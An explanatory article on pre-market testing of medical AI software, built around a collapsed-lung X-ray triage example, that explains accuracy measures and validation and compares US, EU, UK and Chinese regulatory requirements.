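# Pre-market testing of medical AI software: what it should establish and what regulators require

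## What is medical AI software, and what is a pre-market test?

Medical AI software is software that uses a trained model for a medical purpose and that regulators treat as a medical device. The model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted using many past examples, so that it can make a prediction for a new one. Some products run by themselves on a hospital server, and others are built into a machine such as a CT scanner. Before selling a product, a developer usually has to complete a pre-market test, which consists of technical and clinical testing that a regulator, or an organisation acting for the regulator, reviews. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Aboy and Minssen, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, most other developed countries regulate medical devices along American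 or European lines. They say pre-market testing is meant to set a baseline for safety and effectiveness, which data from real use can later add to.

Suppose a company has built a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In a collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung shrinks inward. A large collapse can kill quickly, and a small one may show on an X-ray only as a thin line that a tired reader can miss. The program gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 100. If the score is high enough, the program flags the X-ray and moves it to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray.

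### What makes software a medical device

Whether a program counts as a medical device depends on the developer's stated purpose, not on the size or ingenuity of the model. That purpose, together with the patients, users and setting the developer names, is the product's intended use. Under American law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease.

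The collapsed-lung program is a device because its maker sells it to speed up the diagnosis of a dangerous condition. If the company sold the same code to a medical school for picking teaching cases out of an archive, it would probably not be one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including certain programs that support a clinician's decisions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note from the law firm Cooley, explains that this decision-support exemption covers only software that does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A program that reads X-rays to advise clinicians is therefore a device, even if its advice is modest.

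Billing software is clearly not a medical device. A program might read the radiologist's finished report and pick the code the hospital uses to charge the insurer. The FDA lists software that determines billing codes or processes insurance claims among its examples of products that are not devices. Its *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online guide for developers, traces this exclusion to the statute, which leaves out certain software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The billing program may well contain a larger model than the X-ray program, but its errors cost somebody money without changing any patient's treatment.

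Documentation tools are harder to classify. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and dictates what she sees, and a program turns her findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. The FDA issued draft guidance on decision support software in 2017 and 2019, a final version in 2022 and a revised one in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's reading, concludes that a documentation tool can stay outside regulation if it does not analyse the underlying image, bases any diagnostic recommendation on "well-understood and accepted sources", and meets the remaining statutory criteria. Covington also points out that the FDA had earlier treated some documentation software as administrative support, which would not need to meet those criteria, and that the agency's view of the full range of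 such tools remains unclear. The FDA could therefore regulate one product and not another that produces the same report, because the first analyses the X-ray and the second only words the radiologist's findings.

### How many products there are

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by 5 December 2025, counting every American route to market. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of them, or 78%. A newer count, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), stood at 1,614 in September 2026, with 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine, the next largest field. The same list has 18 authorisations for 2016 and 335 for 2025. Radiology leads because its images are already digital, and hospitals hold millions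 of them, each with a specialist's written report attached.

New products account for only part of the gap between the two totals. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide that tabulates the entries by date, reports that the September version covers decisions only up to 29 June 2026 and that 181 of its entries date from 2026. The other 76 or so in the gap are probably devices from 2025 or earlier that were added late; the trade publication MedTech Dive notes that the FDA sometimes adds older devices. The list is also incomplete. The FDA's page for it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, explains that the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in each device's public summary and by the device's classification. This method can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI, so any total is best read as a minimum.

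### One hundred X-rays

To build its program, the company collects, say, 200,000 old chest X-rays on which someone has already marked whether the lung had collapsed. These are the training data. To measure how well the finished program works, the company needs other X-rays that were not used to build it. These are the test data.

The separation matters because a model can score well by relying on irrelevant features of the data. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for developers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, that have a ruler in the frame. A model trained on such pictures can learn to detect rulers instead, and it will pass the test if the test pictures come from the same clinic and also contain rulers. The FDA therefore wants developers to keep the test data inaccessible to the people who build the model,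 and in general to take them from hospitals that supplied no training data.

A test also needs a reference standard, which is the means of deciding what is true of each test case. The FDA defines it as the best available representative truth about each patient's condition. For a collapsed lung, it might be the judgment of three chest radiologists, each reading the X-ray alone, or a CT scan taken within an hour of the X-ray, which shows small pockets of air that may not be visible on the X-ray. When clinicians make the judgment, the FDA asks the developer how many there were, what qualifications they had, what information they saw and how much they disagreed.

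In an example test of 100 X-rays, 20 show a collapsed lung and 80 do not, according to the reference standard. The program scores each X-ray. The last two columns give the program's accuracy if it flags every X-ray in a given row and the rows above it.

| Score | Collapsed lung (20 cases) | No collapsed lung (80 cases) | Sensitivity if flagging from this row up | Specificity if flagging from this row up |
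|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 12 | 2 | 60% | 97.5% |
| 50 to 79 | 6 | 10 | 90% | 85% |
| 20 to 49 | 1 | 20 | 95% | 60% |
| 0 to 19 | 1 | 48 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose the company sets the program to flag every X-ray that scores 50 or more, a cut-off called the operating threshold. The program then flags 12 + 6 = 18 of the 20 collapsed lungs. Its sensitivity, the share of cases with the disease that it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. It leaves 20 + 48 = 68 of the 80 cases without a collapsed lung unflagged. Its specificity, the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged, is 68/80, or 85%. In the hospital, the program would move twelve patients without a collapsed lung up the queue and leave two patients with a collapsed lung waiting their turn.

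If the company raises the threshold to 80, the false flags drop from twelve to two, but the program misses eight collapsed lungs. If it lowers the threshold to 20, the program misses only one but raises 32 false flags. With the same model, lowering the threshold to catch more collapsed lungs eventually adds false flags, and only a better model can reduce both kinds of error together.

AUC measures how well the model separates the two groups without settling on any threshold. Pick one of the 20 collapsed lungs and one of the other 80 cases at random: the AUC is the chance that the collapsed lung has the higher score. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. In the table, the collapsed lung sits in a higher row in 1,392 of them and in the same row in 152. Counting each same-row pair as half a win gives

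AUC ≈ (1,392 + 76) / 1,600 ≈ 0.92.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. AUC is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what will happen on a ward, because one program with an AUC of 0.92 may miss two collapsed lungs while another with the same AUC misses eight.

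Errors in the reference standard also affect all these figures. Suppose the panel was wrong about the collapsed lung that scored below 20, and it was really a fold of skin, which can produce a similar line on an X-ray. Correcting that label would raise the sensitivity at a threshold of 50 from 18/20 (90%) to 18/19 (about 95%), with no change to the program.

### Two meanings of "validation"

An engineer would probably say that the company's threshold of 50 came out of validation, a term that a regulator could easily misunderstand. Between training a model and testing it, developers usually compare several versions on a batch of cases outside the training data and keep the version and threshold that do best. In machine learning, this stage is called validation and the batch is called the validation set. Its purpose is to tune a product that the developer is still changing.

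Regulators use "validation" to mean proof that the finished product is fit for its intended use. The FDA's draft guidance quotes a US regulation that defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA keeps to that definition and advises developers not to call training and tuning "validation" when they apply to sell a device. It calls training, tuning and the checks that go with tuning "development", and reserves "test data" for the data used afterwards. The guidance is a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. The quoted definition was part of a binding regulation, but in February 2026 a new rule replaced most of that regulation with ISO 13485, an international quality standard whose requirements the FDA regards as substantially similar.

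Confusing the two senses of "validation" can mislead buyers. Suppose the company tries 40 versions of its model on the same 500 X-rays and keeps the one that scores best. That version is probably one of the better ones, but it also probably happens to suit those 500 images, so its score will tend to overstate how well it does on new ones. An engineer can honestly report that score as a "validation AUC" of 0.95, but a hospital buyer who takes the word in the regulator's sense will believe the company has proved something it has not yet tested. The regulator's sense also covers how people use the product. For the collapsed-lung program, that includes whether radiologists understand what the flag means, which a tuning score doesn't measure.

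### The course of a pre-market test

The company first writes down the intended use, which here covers adults in emergency departments, X-rays from named makes of machine, and a radiologist who reads every picture whether or not the program flags it. It then freezes the version, including the threshold, because results for one version may not hold for the next. The FDA asks which version the developer tested and how it differs from the one for sale, so that nobody can adjust the model to suit the test data afterwards. Next the company writes the protocol, which sets out the test cases, the reference standard, the statistical analysis and the result that will count as success. It can ask the FDA to comment on this plan before going further. The technical test checks, for example, whether the software accepts files from the different machines and gives the same picture the same score twice.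 The clinical test then measures how accurate the program is on patients' cases. This may be a standalone test, which measures the software's own output with no clinician involved, as in the table of 100 X-rays, or a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. The FDA says the choice depends on how far clinicians rely on their own judgement when they use the product, and some products need both. The company submits the results, with a description of the model and its data, through whichever route to market applies. If the reviewers have questions, the company must answer them, sometimes with a fresh analysis or more data, before it can sell the program.

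## What does a pre-market test have to establish?

A pre-market test has to establish that the product does what its developer claims, for the patients and users the developer names, at a risk that the benefit justifies. Regulators in many countries divide this task in the same way, following the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that writes common principles for its members to adopt. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) covers medical software that runs on its own, outside any machine. For every such product, IMDRF expects the developer to answer three questions:

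1. Clinical association: does the software's output have an established link to the medical condition?
2. Analytical validation: does the software process its input correctly and give accurate, reliable and precise output?
3. Clinical validation: does using that output achieve the intended purpose, in the intended patients, in the course of real care?

The document is not binding. The FDA adopted it as American guidance in 2017 but withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), a note by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Yet in the status report that IMDRF (2026) published in September, the United States still lists itself as following the document in full, alongside the European Union, China, Brazil and Australia. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom follow it in part. The EU version, *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation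 (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020), comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states. It keeps the same three parts under slightly different names.

### How a product can pass two and fail the other

MDCG gives the example of an app that uses motion and sound sensors to judge how well a person sleeps. The maker also claims that the app can estimate whether CPAP will work for that person. CPAP is a treatment for sleep apnoea in which a machine blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. Even if the app calculates its sleep score correctly and doctors use it successfully to follow their patients' sleep, the CPAP estimate can still fail on clinical association. Research ties good sleep to general health, but according to MDCG nobody has firmly established that sleep quality predicts whether CPAP will work. MDCG proposes studying existing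 patient data to see whether it does.

That study would also help show that the estimate is useful, so the questions about association and purpose overlap. MDCG accepts this and treats the three parts as a way of organising evidence, with no fixed order. The amount of work varies by product. Radiologists have long diagnosed collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, so the company in the running example can answer the question about association by citing the literature. IMDRF contrasts such cases with software that combines unusual inputs, such as mood or pollen count, with gait and blood pressure to detect early illness. The developer of such software would probably have to show that those inputs are linked to the illness.

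A programming mistake can make a product fail analytical validation even when its clinical results look good. While training a model, developers often crop or shift the images at random so that the model does not memorise them. Suppose the company accidentally leaves this step switched on in the finished program. The same X-ray might then score 47 and, a minute later, 53, on either side of the threshold of 50. Over several hundred X-rays the changes may largely cancel out, and a clinical study may find good accuracy and shorter waits. But because the output is not repeatable, a hospital investigating a missed collapse could run the same X-ray again, see a flag, and conclude that nothing was wrong. The technical test is meant to catch such faults by having the company score the same X-ray more than once.

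A program can also be right about every X-ray and still fail clinical validation. Doctors often treat a large collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and then take more X-rays to check that the lung is expanding again. Some of these X-rays still show air around the lung, so the program correctly flags them. If they make up most of the flags, the program mostly moves patients up the queue whose doctors already know the diagnosis, while everyone else waits longer. An accuracy figure would not reveal this, so the company would have to check which patients moved up and whether their X-rays needed to be read sooner.

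### Failures, risks, users and the width of the claim

Regulators also want to know where a product fails. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a rule for software that sorts radiology images by urgency. The labelling must describe situations in which the product may fail or perform below its expected level, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. For the collapsed-lung program, one such situation is a patient lying flat. The air then tends to collect at the front of the chest instead of the top of the lung, and the usual thin line may not appear. A company that has looked for this problem can warn radiologists about it or exclude those X-rays from the intended use.

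The benefit of a product also has to outweigh its risks. MDCG wants developers to judge both against the current state of medical practice. A program that misses one collapsed lung in ten might be a clear improvement in a hospital where radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, but it would be of little use where a radiologist reads each one within minutes.

People disagree about how much a human check reduces the risk. In *Expert advice on criteria for the regulatory evaluation of ML and AI*, a report from a European project on evidence for medical devices, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2023) argue that a product should not count as low-risk merely because a person is supposed to check its output. The check depends on that person's expertise, and less experienced users, who might gain most from the software, are also less able to oversee it. This argument applies less to the collapsed-lung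 program than to software that proposes a diagnosis, because the radiologist reads each X-ray anyway. It still applies somewhat, because a tired radiologist may look less carefully at an X-ray the program has not flagged.

The intended users also have to be able to use the product safely. IMDRF asks for evidence that they get meaningful results "through predictable and reliable use". The collapsed-lung program could be very accurate and still cause harm if trainees on a night shift took the absence of a flag to mean the lung was normal.

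Finally, the developer should not claim more than its evidence supports. MDCG wants separate support for each claimed benefit and each medical use. Among other options, IMDRF suggests that a developer without enough evidence change the intended use to one the available evidence does support. *AIMI-Triage CXR PTX*, an entry in the consultancy Innolitics' index of FDA clearances, describes a product that sorts chest X-rays from acute care and whose claim covers only moderate to large collapsed lungs. Small ones are harder to see and usually less urgent, so leaving them out makes the claim easier to prove without losing much of its value.

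### The intended-use statement of the collapsed-lung program

The company in the running example now has to put its own claim in writing. It submits this statement:

> The software analyses frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, taken in hospital emergency departments on the listed makes of X-ray machine. It moves X-rays with suspected collapsed lungs up the radiologist's reading queue. A radiologist reads every X-ray, whether or not the software flags it. The software does not mark any part of the image, and clinicians should not base decisions on its output alone.

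Each part of the statement gives the company something to show.

| Words in the statement | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| "frontal chest X-rays" | The program is accurate on both kinds of frontal X-ray: those taken from behind, usually with the patient standing, and those taken from in front, often in bed |
| "patients aged 18 or over" | It works for young adults and for the very old |
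| "in hospital emergency departments" | It works on patients like those in emergency departments, including people with other conditions that hide or resemble a collapsed lung |
| "the listed makes of X-ray machine" | It can open the files from every listed make and stays accurate on them |
| "prioritises" | It flags enough collapsed lungs, with few enough false flags, for radiologists to reach those patients sooner |
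| "A radiologist reads every X-ray" | It never removes an X-ray from the queue, and X-rays without a flag do not wait dangerously long |
| "should not base decisions on its output alone" | Users understand a flag as a reason to look sooner, and do not take a missing flag as reassurance |

Real products have similar statements. In August 2023 the FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that flags adult chest X-rays for suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. According to the public summary (FDA, 2023), the program does not point to parts of the image, "nor is it intended to rule out the target conditions". For collapsed lungs, Qure.ai tested it on 613 X-rays from US hospitals, and three experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The program flagged 190 of the 201 X-rays with a collapsed lung and left 397 of the other 412 unflagged.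 About three quarters of the training data came from India and only 4% from the United States, but Qure.ai tested the program on American X-rays because it wanted permission to sell the program in the US.

Different kinds of evidence can support the claim that software "prioritises" X-rays. The US rule requires proof of "effective triage" and gives a shorter time to review as an example. For HealthPNX, an earlier collapsed-lung program, Innolitics lists a triage time of about 8 minutes, against about 69 minutes under standard care. The Qure.ai summary reports that a notification took 10 seconds on average to reach the hospital's system. That figure measures the software's speed, and a radiologist might still take an hour to open the X-ray. The FDA cleared both products. Accurate, fast flags should lead to earlier reading if radiologists work from the top of the queue, but the Qure.ai figures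 do not show whether radiologists do this.

### Changing "prioritises" to "rules out"

Now suppose the company's sales team wants to change one phrase in the second sentence, so that it reads, "It rules out suspected collapsed lungs in the radiologist's reading queue." The model, the threshold and all the other sentences stay the same.

If 200 of 10,000 emergency X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the program has the same 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity as in the earlier test of 100 X-rays, it would flag 180 of the collapsed lungs and miss 20. It would also flag 1,470 X-rays without a collapse.

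If the program only prioritises, the 20 missed patients stay in the queue. They may wait longer than they would without it, because flagged X-rays, most of them false alarms, move ahead of theirs, but a radiologist eventually reads their X-rays. If the program rules out, an emergency doctor may send some of the same 20 people home before the radiologist has looked, so the statement's assurance that a radiologist reads every X-ray no longer protects them.

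The new claim can also look better supported than it is. Of the 8,350 X-rays the program leaves unflagged, 8,330 (99.8%) are from patients with no collapsed lung. But only 2% of the 10,000 patients have a collapsed lung, so a useless program that cleared everyone would be right 98% of the time.

The company would therefore have to add several things to its list:

- Higher sensitivity, including for small collapses. It could no longer leave these out, as AIMI-Triage does, unless it said that it ruled out only the larger ones.
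- A stronger reference standard. A panel reading the X-ray is good enough to show that the program finds what a radiologist would find. To show that the patient has no collapsed lung, the company would probably need the more sensitive CT scans for many cases.
- A safe response to unreadable pictures. A program that prioritises can leave a blurred X-ray in its normal place. A program that rules out has to tell the doctor that it has no answer, because the lack of a flag now counts as a result.
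- Tests with emergency doctors. They now act on the output, and the original plan involved only radiologists.
- Follow-up of the patients the program cleared, to find out whether any of them came back with a collapsed lung.

The product's regulatory position would change too. The US rule for triage software covers products that help prioritise images while every case still gets normal care by default, so a program that rules out disease would probably need another category. US rules also require different evidence for different uses. For example, developers of software that marks suspicious areas for clinicians must show that clinicians read images better with it, which the triage rule does not require. On IMDRF's risk scale, from I to IV, software that drives decisions in a critical condition is in category III, and software that diagnoses one is in IV. Changing the phrase would probably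 move the program from III to IV.

### What the test does not have to prove

The collapsed-lung program can pass its test without evidence that it saves lives. MDCG explains that the benefit of medical software may be accurate information about a patient, while the final outcome depends on further tests and treatments. IMDRF also accepts as clinically meaningful the results tied to the software's function, such as diagnosis. The company also doesn't have to show that the program saves money. Rademakers and colleagues distinguish market authorisation, which concerns safety and performance, from market access, in which bodies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence weigh cost against value.

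The test also cannot show that the program works in every hospital. Only 12 of Qure.ai's 613 test X-rays were known to come from the southern United States, and the region was unknown for another 145. Rademakers and colleagues think a product will probably be used on patients who differ somewhat from those in its test, even when developers choose their data carefully. For low-risk products with a good balance of benefit and risk, they would accept evidence that is strong for patients overall but weaker for some subgroups, provided the product carries a warning about those subgroups and more data are collected after sale. They reason that excluding small groups could leave those patients without a useful tool.

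The main argument for these limits is that a developer should have to prove only what its product does. The company controls which X-rays its program flags, but it does not control how quickly a surgeon arrives or whether the ward has a free bed. Few patients die because an X-ray waited in a queue, so a trial that measured survival would have to be very large, and the company might replace the model before the results came in. Meanwhile, hospitals without the program would go on reading X-rays in order of arrival.

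However, accurate information helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. In the chest-drain example, the program's flags are correct, but patients don't benefit. Rademakers and colleagues also observe that developers often prove performance under conditions not relevant to clinical practice. Whatever the test leaves out is then left to hospitals, many of which cannot run their own studies, or to monitoring after sale. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from pre-market review, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, 2026).

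These objections matter more for some claims than others. A company that says its program gets X-rays read sooner can support the claim by measuring waiting times, and a hospital can check the same figure. A company that says its program rules out a collapsed lung is asking doctors to send people home based on its output. Evidence about only how well the program reads X-rays is much too little for that claim, because the harm from a mistake would happen after the patient had left.

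## Which laws require the test, and who checks the results?

The evidence the collapsed-lung company must submit, and who receives it, depends on where it wants to sell. All the jurisdictions described here regulate medical AI software mainly through their general medical device laws, which sort devices by risk and require more evidence for the riskier ones. The developer usually runs or pays for the tests. The jurisdictions differ in what the developer has to prove, who reviews the results, and when data from patients are compulsory.

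A company can test its program on existing patient data, such as X-rays that hospitals took for other reasons, or run a new study in which doctors use the program on patients as they arrive. Regulators often accept existing images for software that reads images. A legal requirement for a "clinical investigation" or "clinical trial" normally means a new study.

### United States

In the United States, the FDA's own staff review the results. There are three main routes to market, and which one applies depends on the product's risk and whether a similar product is already on sale.

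Most developers use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must leave the new product as safe and effective as the predicate without raising new kinds of safety questions. The collapsed-lung company could name HealthPNX, the earlier program with the same purpose, as its predicate and compare the two programs' inputs, outputs and accuracy. If the FDA agrees that they are equivalent, it clears the new one.

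Equivalence is easier to show than benefit, because the developer only has to match the predicate. If the predicate mostly flags patients who already have a chest drain, a new program that flags the same X-rays is equivalent to it and just as unhelpful. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the 510(k) route does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that the predicate may have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing. They also cite a finding that a third of the AI devices cleared this way originate from devices that contained no AI.

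Small losses can also add up. For example, a program might detect collapsed lungs with a sensitivity of 90%, and the FDA might accept a successor with 88% because the difference is minor. A third developer could then name the successor as its predicate and reach 86%. If this continues, the fifth successor has a sensitivity of 80% and misses 200 of every 1,000 collapsed lungs, where the original missed 100. Lin and colleagues warn that such risks could accumulate over generations of devices, though they do not measure how often this happens.

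The FDA can limit such drift. For many types of software, a regulation sets requirements, called special controls, that every product of that type must meet whatever its predicate achieved, such as the requirement that triage software show "effective triage". Equivalence also saves effort. Once someone has shown that sorting X-rays by urgency gets the serious ones read sooner, later developers can reasonably concentrate on showing that their own flags are accurate. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the evidence for the first product.

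The first product of a new type has no predicate, but if its risk is low or moderate, the developer can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA then judges the product on its own evidence and, if satisfied, creates a new category with its own special controls. Later developers can use the product as a predicate. The triage category began this way in 2018 with ContaCT, Viz.ai's program that checks CT scans for signs of stroke. The collapsed-lung company might need the De Novo route if it changed its claim to "rules out", which falls outside the triage category.

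Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to class III, the highest of the three US risk classes. The developer has to provide reasonable assurance, based on valid scientific evidence, that the product is safe and effective. This nearly always requires a clinical study.

Lin and colleagues counted the routes for the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late July 2023:

| Route | Devices | Share |
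|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 668 | 96.7% |
| De Novo | 20 | 2.9% |
| Premarket approval | 3 | 0.4% |

The FDA's list has more than doubled since then, so the shares may have changed slightly. The 510(k) route is still very important for radiology software, since the FDA refused in April 2026 to exempt certain products from it.

No general US rule requires a new study for a 510(k). In practice, the FDA expects developers of image-reading software to report its accuracy on images from real patients, but those images can come from an archive.

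### European Union

In the European Union, a developer must show that its product meets the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. The main document is the clinical evaluation, in which the developer gathers and assesses clinical data on the product. Developers can organise it around MDCG's three parts.

The data can come from published research, from the developer's own tests or from an equivalent product. Equivalence is harder to use in Europe than in the United States. A European developer must have enough access to the other company's data to justify the comparison, and competitors have little reason to grant it. An American developer can often work from the public summary of the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison.

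In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, most of them private companies, review the evidence. National authorities designate and inspect them, but the developer chooses one and pays its fees. Unlike a public agency, a notified body therefore has a commercial reason to keep its clients. If it is satisfied with the evidence, it issues a certificate, and the developer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The EU tightened its supervision of these bodies after the PIP scandal, in which a French company with a valid certificate sold breast implants containing industrial silicone.

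Developers can skip the notified body only for class I, the lowest class, where they declare compliance themselves. Little diagnostic software qualifies, because software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. The collapsed-lung program would probably be in class IIb. A version that ruled out collapsed lungs could end up in class III, since doctors might send home a patient who then dies. But the classification depends on judgement. For example, in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which issues reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

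The class also determines whether a new study is compulsory. Developers of implants and class III devices must normally run a clinical investigation. IPN's *EU MDR*, a note from a Portuguese technology institute, reports that on 20 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a longer list of exemptions for well-established technologies, which are devices with common, stable designs and a long history of use on the EU market. A new AI program is unlikely to fit that description. Developers of class IIa and IIb software can often rely on tests with existing images, provided the notified body accepts that those tests support the claim.

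### The EU AI Act and the date for medical devices

European developers will also have to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under a law listed in Section A of the act's Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the Medical Device Regulation is on this list. Most AI medical devices need assessment by a notified body, so most are automatically high-risk.

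The developer of a high-risk system has duties concerning data quality, risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among others. Many of these overlap with device law, and the main additions concern problems particular to AI, such as biased data.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to a second group that includes medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, confirms this from the amended article. The previous date for the second group was 2 August 2027, so medical device companies gained one year.

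The amendment did not change the basic treatment of medical devices. During the negotiations the European Parliament proposed moving them from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly and legislators instead write similar requirements into the law for each type of product. Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe, a trade association that had campaigned for a single route through device law, was openly disappointed. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

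Some details did change, and they could matter a good deal to a company planning its tests:

- **Overlapping duties.** By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. Until then developers have to plan for both sets of rules.
- **Products already on sale.** If the collapsed-lung company starts selling its program in the EU before August 2028, it can go on selling it without meeting the new duties as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design after that date brings all of them into force, so a company that often replaces its model will not benefit for long.
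- **Notified bodies.** Bodies that already work under device law may assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. If few bodies have obtained a designation under the AI Act by then, developers could face a queue.
- **Minor features.** An AI feature that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. This could help the maker of a CT scanner with an AI scheduling aid. It does nothing for the collapsed-lung program, which is itself the medical device.

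The law may change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the device regulations and the AI Act's list. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament favoured a similar approach in the 2026 negotiations but did not get it, so the proposal may not be adopted.

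### United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a government response to an advisory council, states that manufacturers must produce documented evidence that the product meets the law's essential requirements for its intended use. These requirements cover the risk that a product is biased or works poorly on patients unlike those in its data.

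In Great Britain, private organisations called approved bodies check the evidence for the higher classes, and products with the CE mark are also accepted. For class I, nobody outside the company reviews the evidence before sale. This matters more in Great Britain than in the EU, because Britain's older rules keep some software in class I that EU law would place in a higher class.

The government sought advice on this system from the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by doctors from the National Health Service (NHS). The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year and published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026. Several of its 44 recommendations concern evidence about products before they are sold.

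*National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a report from the British health technology news site HTN, explains that the commission wants to reconsider how software is classified because developers declare many AI products to be class I themselves. As a result, little is known about the products' risks and benefits, and some may need outside checks before anyone uses them. The commission also wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device, so that developers know whether their software is one.

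The commission also doubts that a single test before sale is enough for software that changes. It expects checking every change in advance to become increasingly impractical for regulators under the present framework. It recommends that the MHRA let developers get planned changes authorised ahead of time, and that monitoring continue throughout a product's life.

The Independent Commission's most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. A few healthcare providers would first use a new product under close supervision, and the developer would collect evidence there before receiving a fuller authorisation. For the collapsed-lung program, this could mean a year in a few emergency departments that record how long each patient waits, which a test on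 archived X-rays cannot measure.

Staged authorisation would let some products onto the market with less evidence at first, which is in some tension with what the commission heard. HTN reports that 61% of respondents to the commission's research thought the present requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on how well hospitals can monitor the products. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the charity that did much of the commission's research, said in the same MHRA announcement that the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

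None of this is law yet. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). However, Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the government has said only that it will explore staged authorisation. The government promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. Until new rules take effect, the collapsed-lung company would still have to meet the 2002 requirements.

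### China

In China, the developer must register its product as safe and effective. The National Medical Products Administration reviews class III products through its Center for Medical Device Evaluation, and provincial regulators review class II products. Software that uses a new type of algorithm to help doctors reach a diagnosis normally falls into class III.

Public laboratories play a larger part in testing in China than in the West. Before the review, a laboratory tests the finished product against written technical requirements. This used to require a state-approved laboratory. Since 2021 a developer with suitable facilities has been able to submit its own report, but many still use outside laboratories. The state's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control has also built standard test sets, including chest CT scans with lung nodules and photographs of the retina, and its staff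 can run a company's software on them.

A standard test set keeps developers from tuning their models to the test images, which the models have never seen, and lets the regulator compare competing products on the same cases, but coverage is limited. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a Chinese platform that encourages such databases, starting with common diseases such as lung cancer and diabetic retinopathy. It says the world is a long way from having databases for all 55,000 entries in the international classification of diseases. A company with a program that detects collapsed lungs might find no national set for that condition. Even a good set becomes less useful over time, as scanners change and developers learn what kinds of cases it contains.

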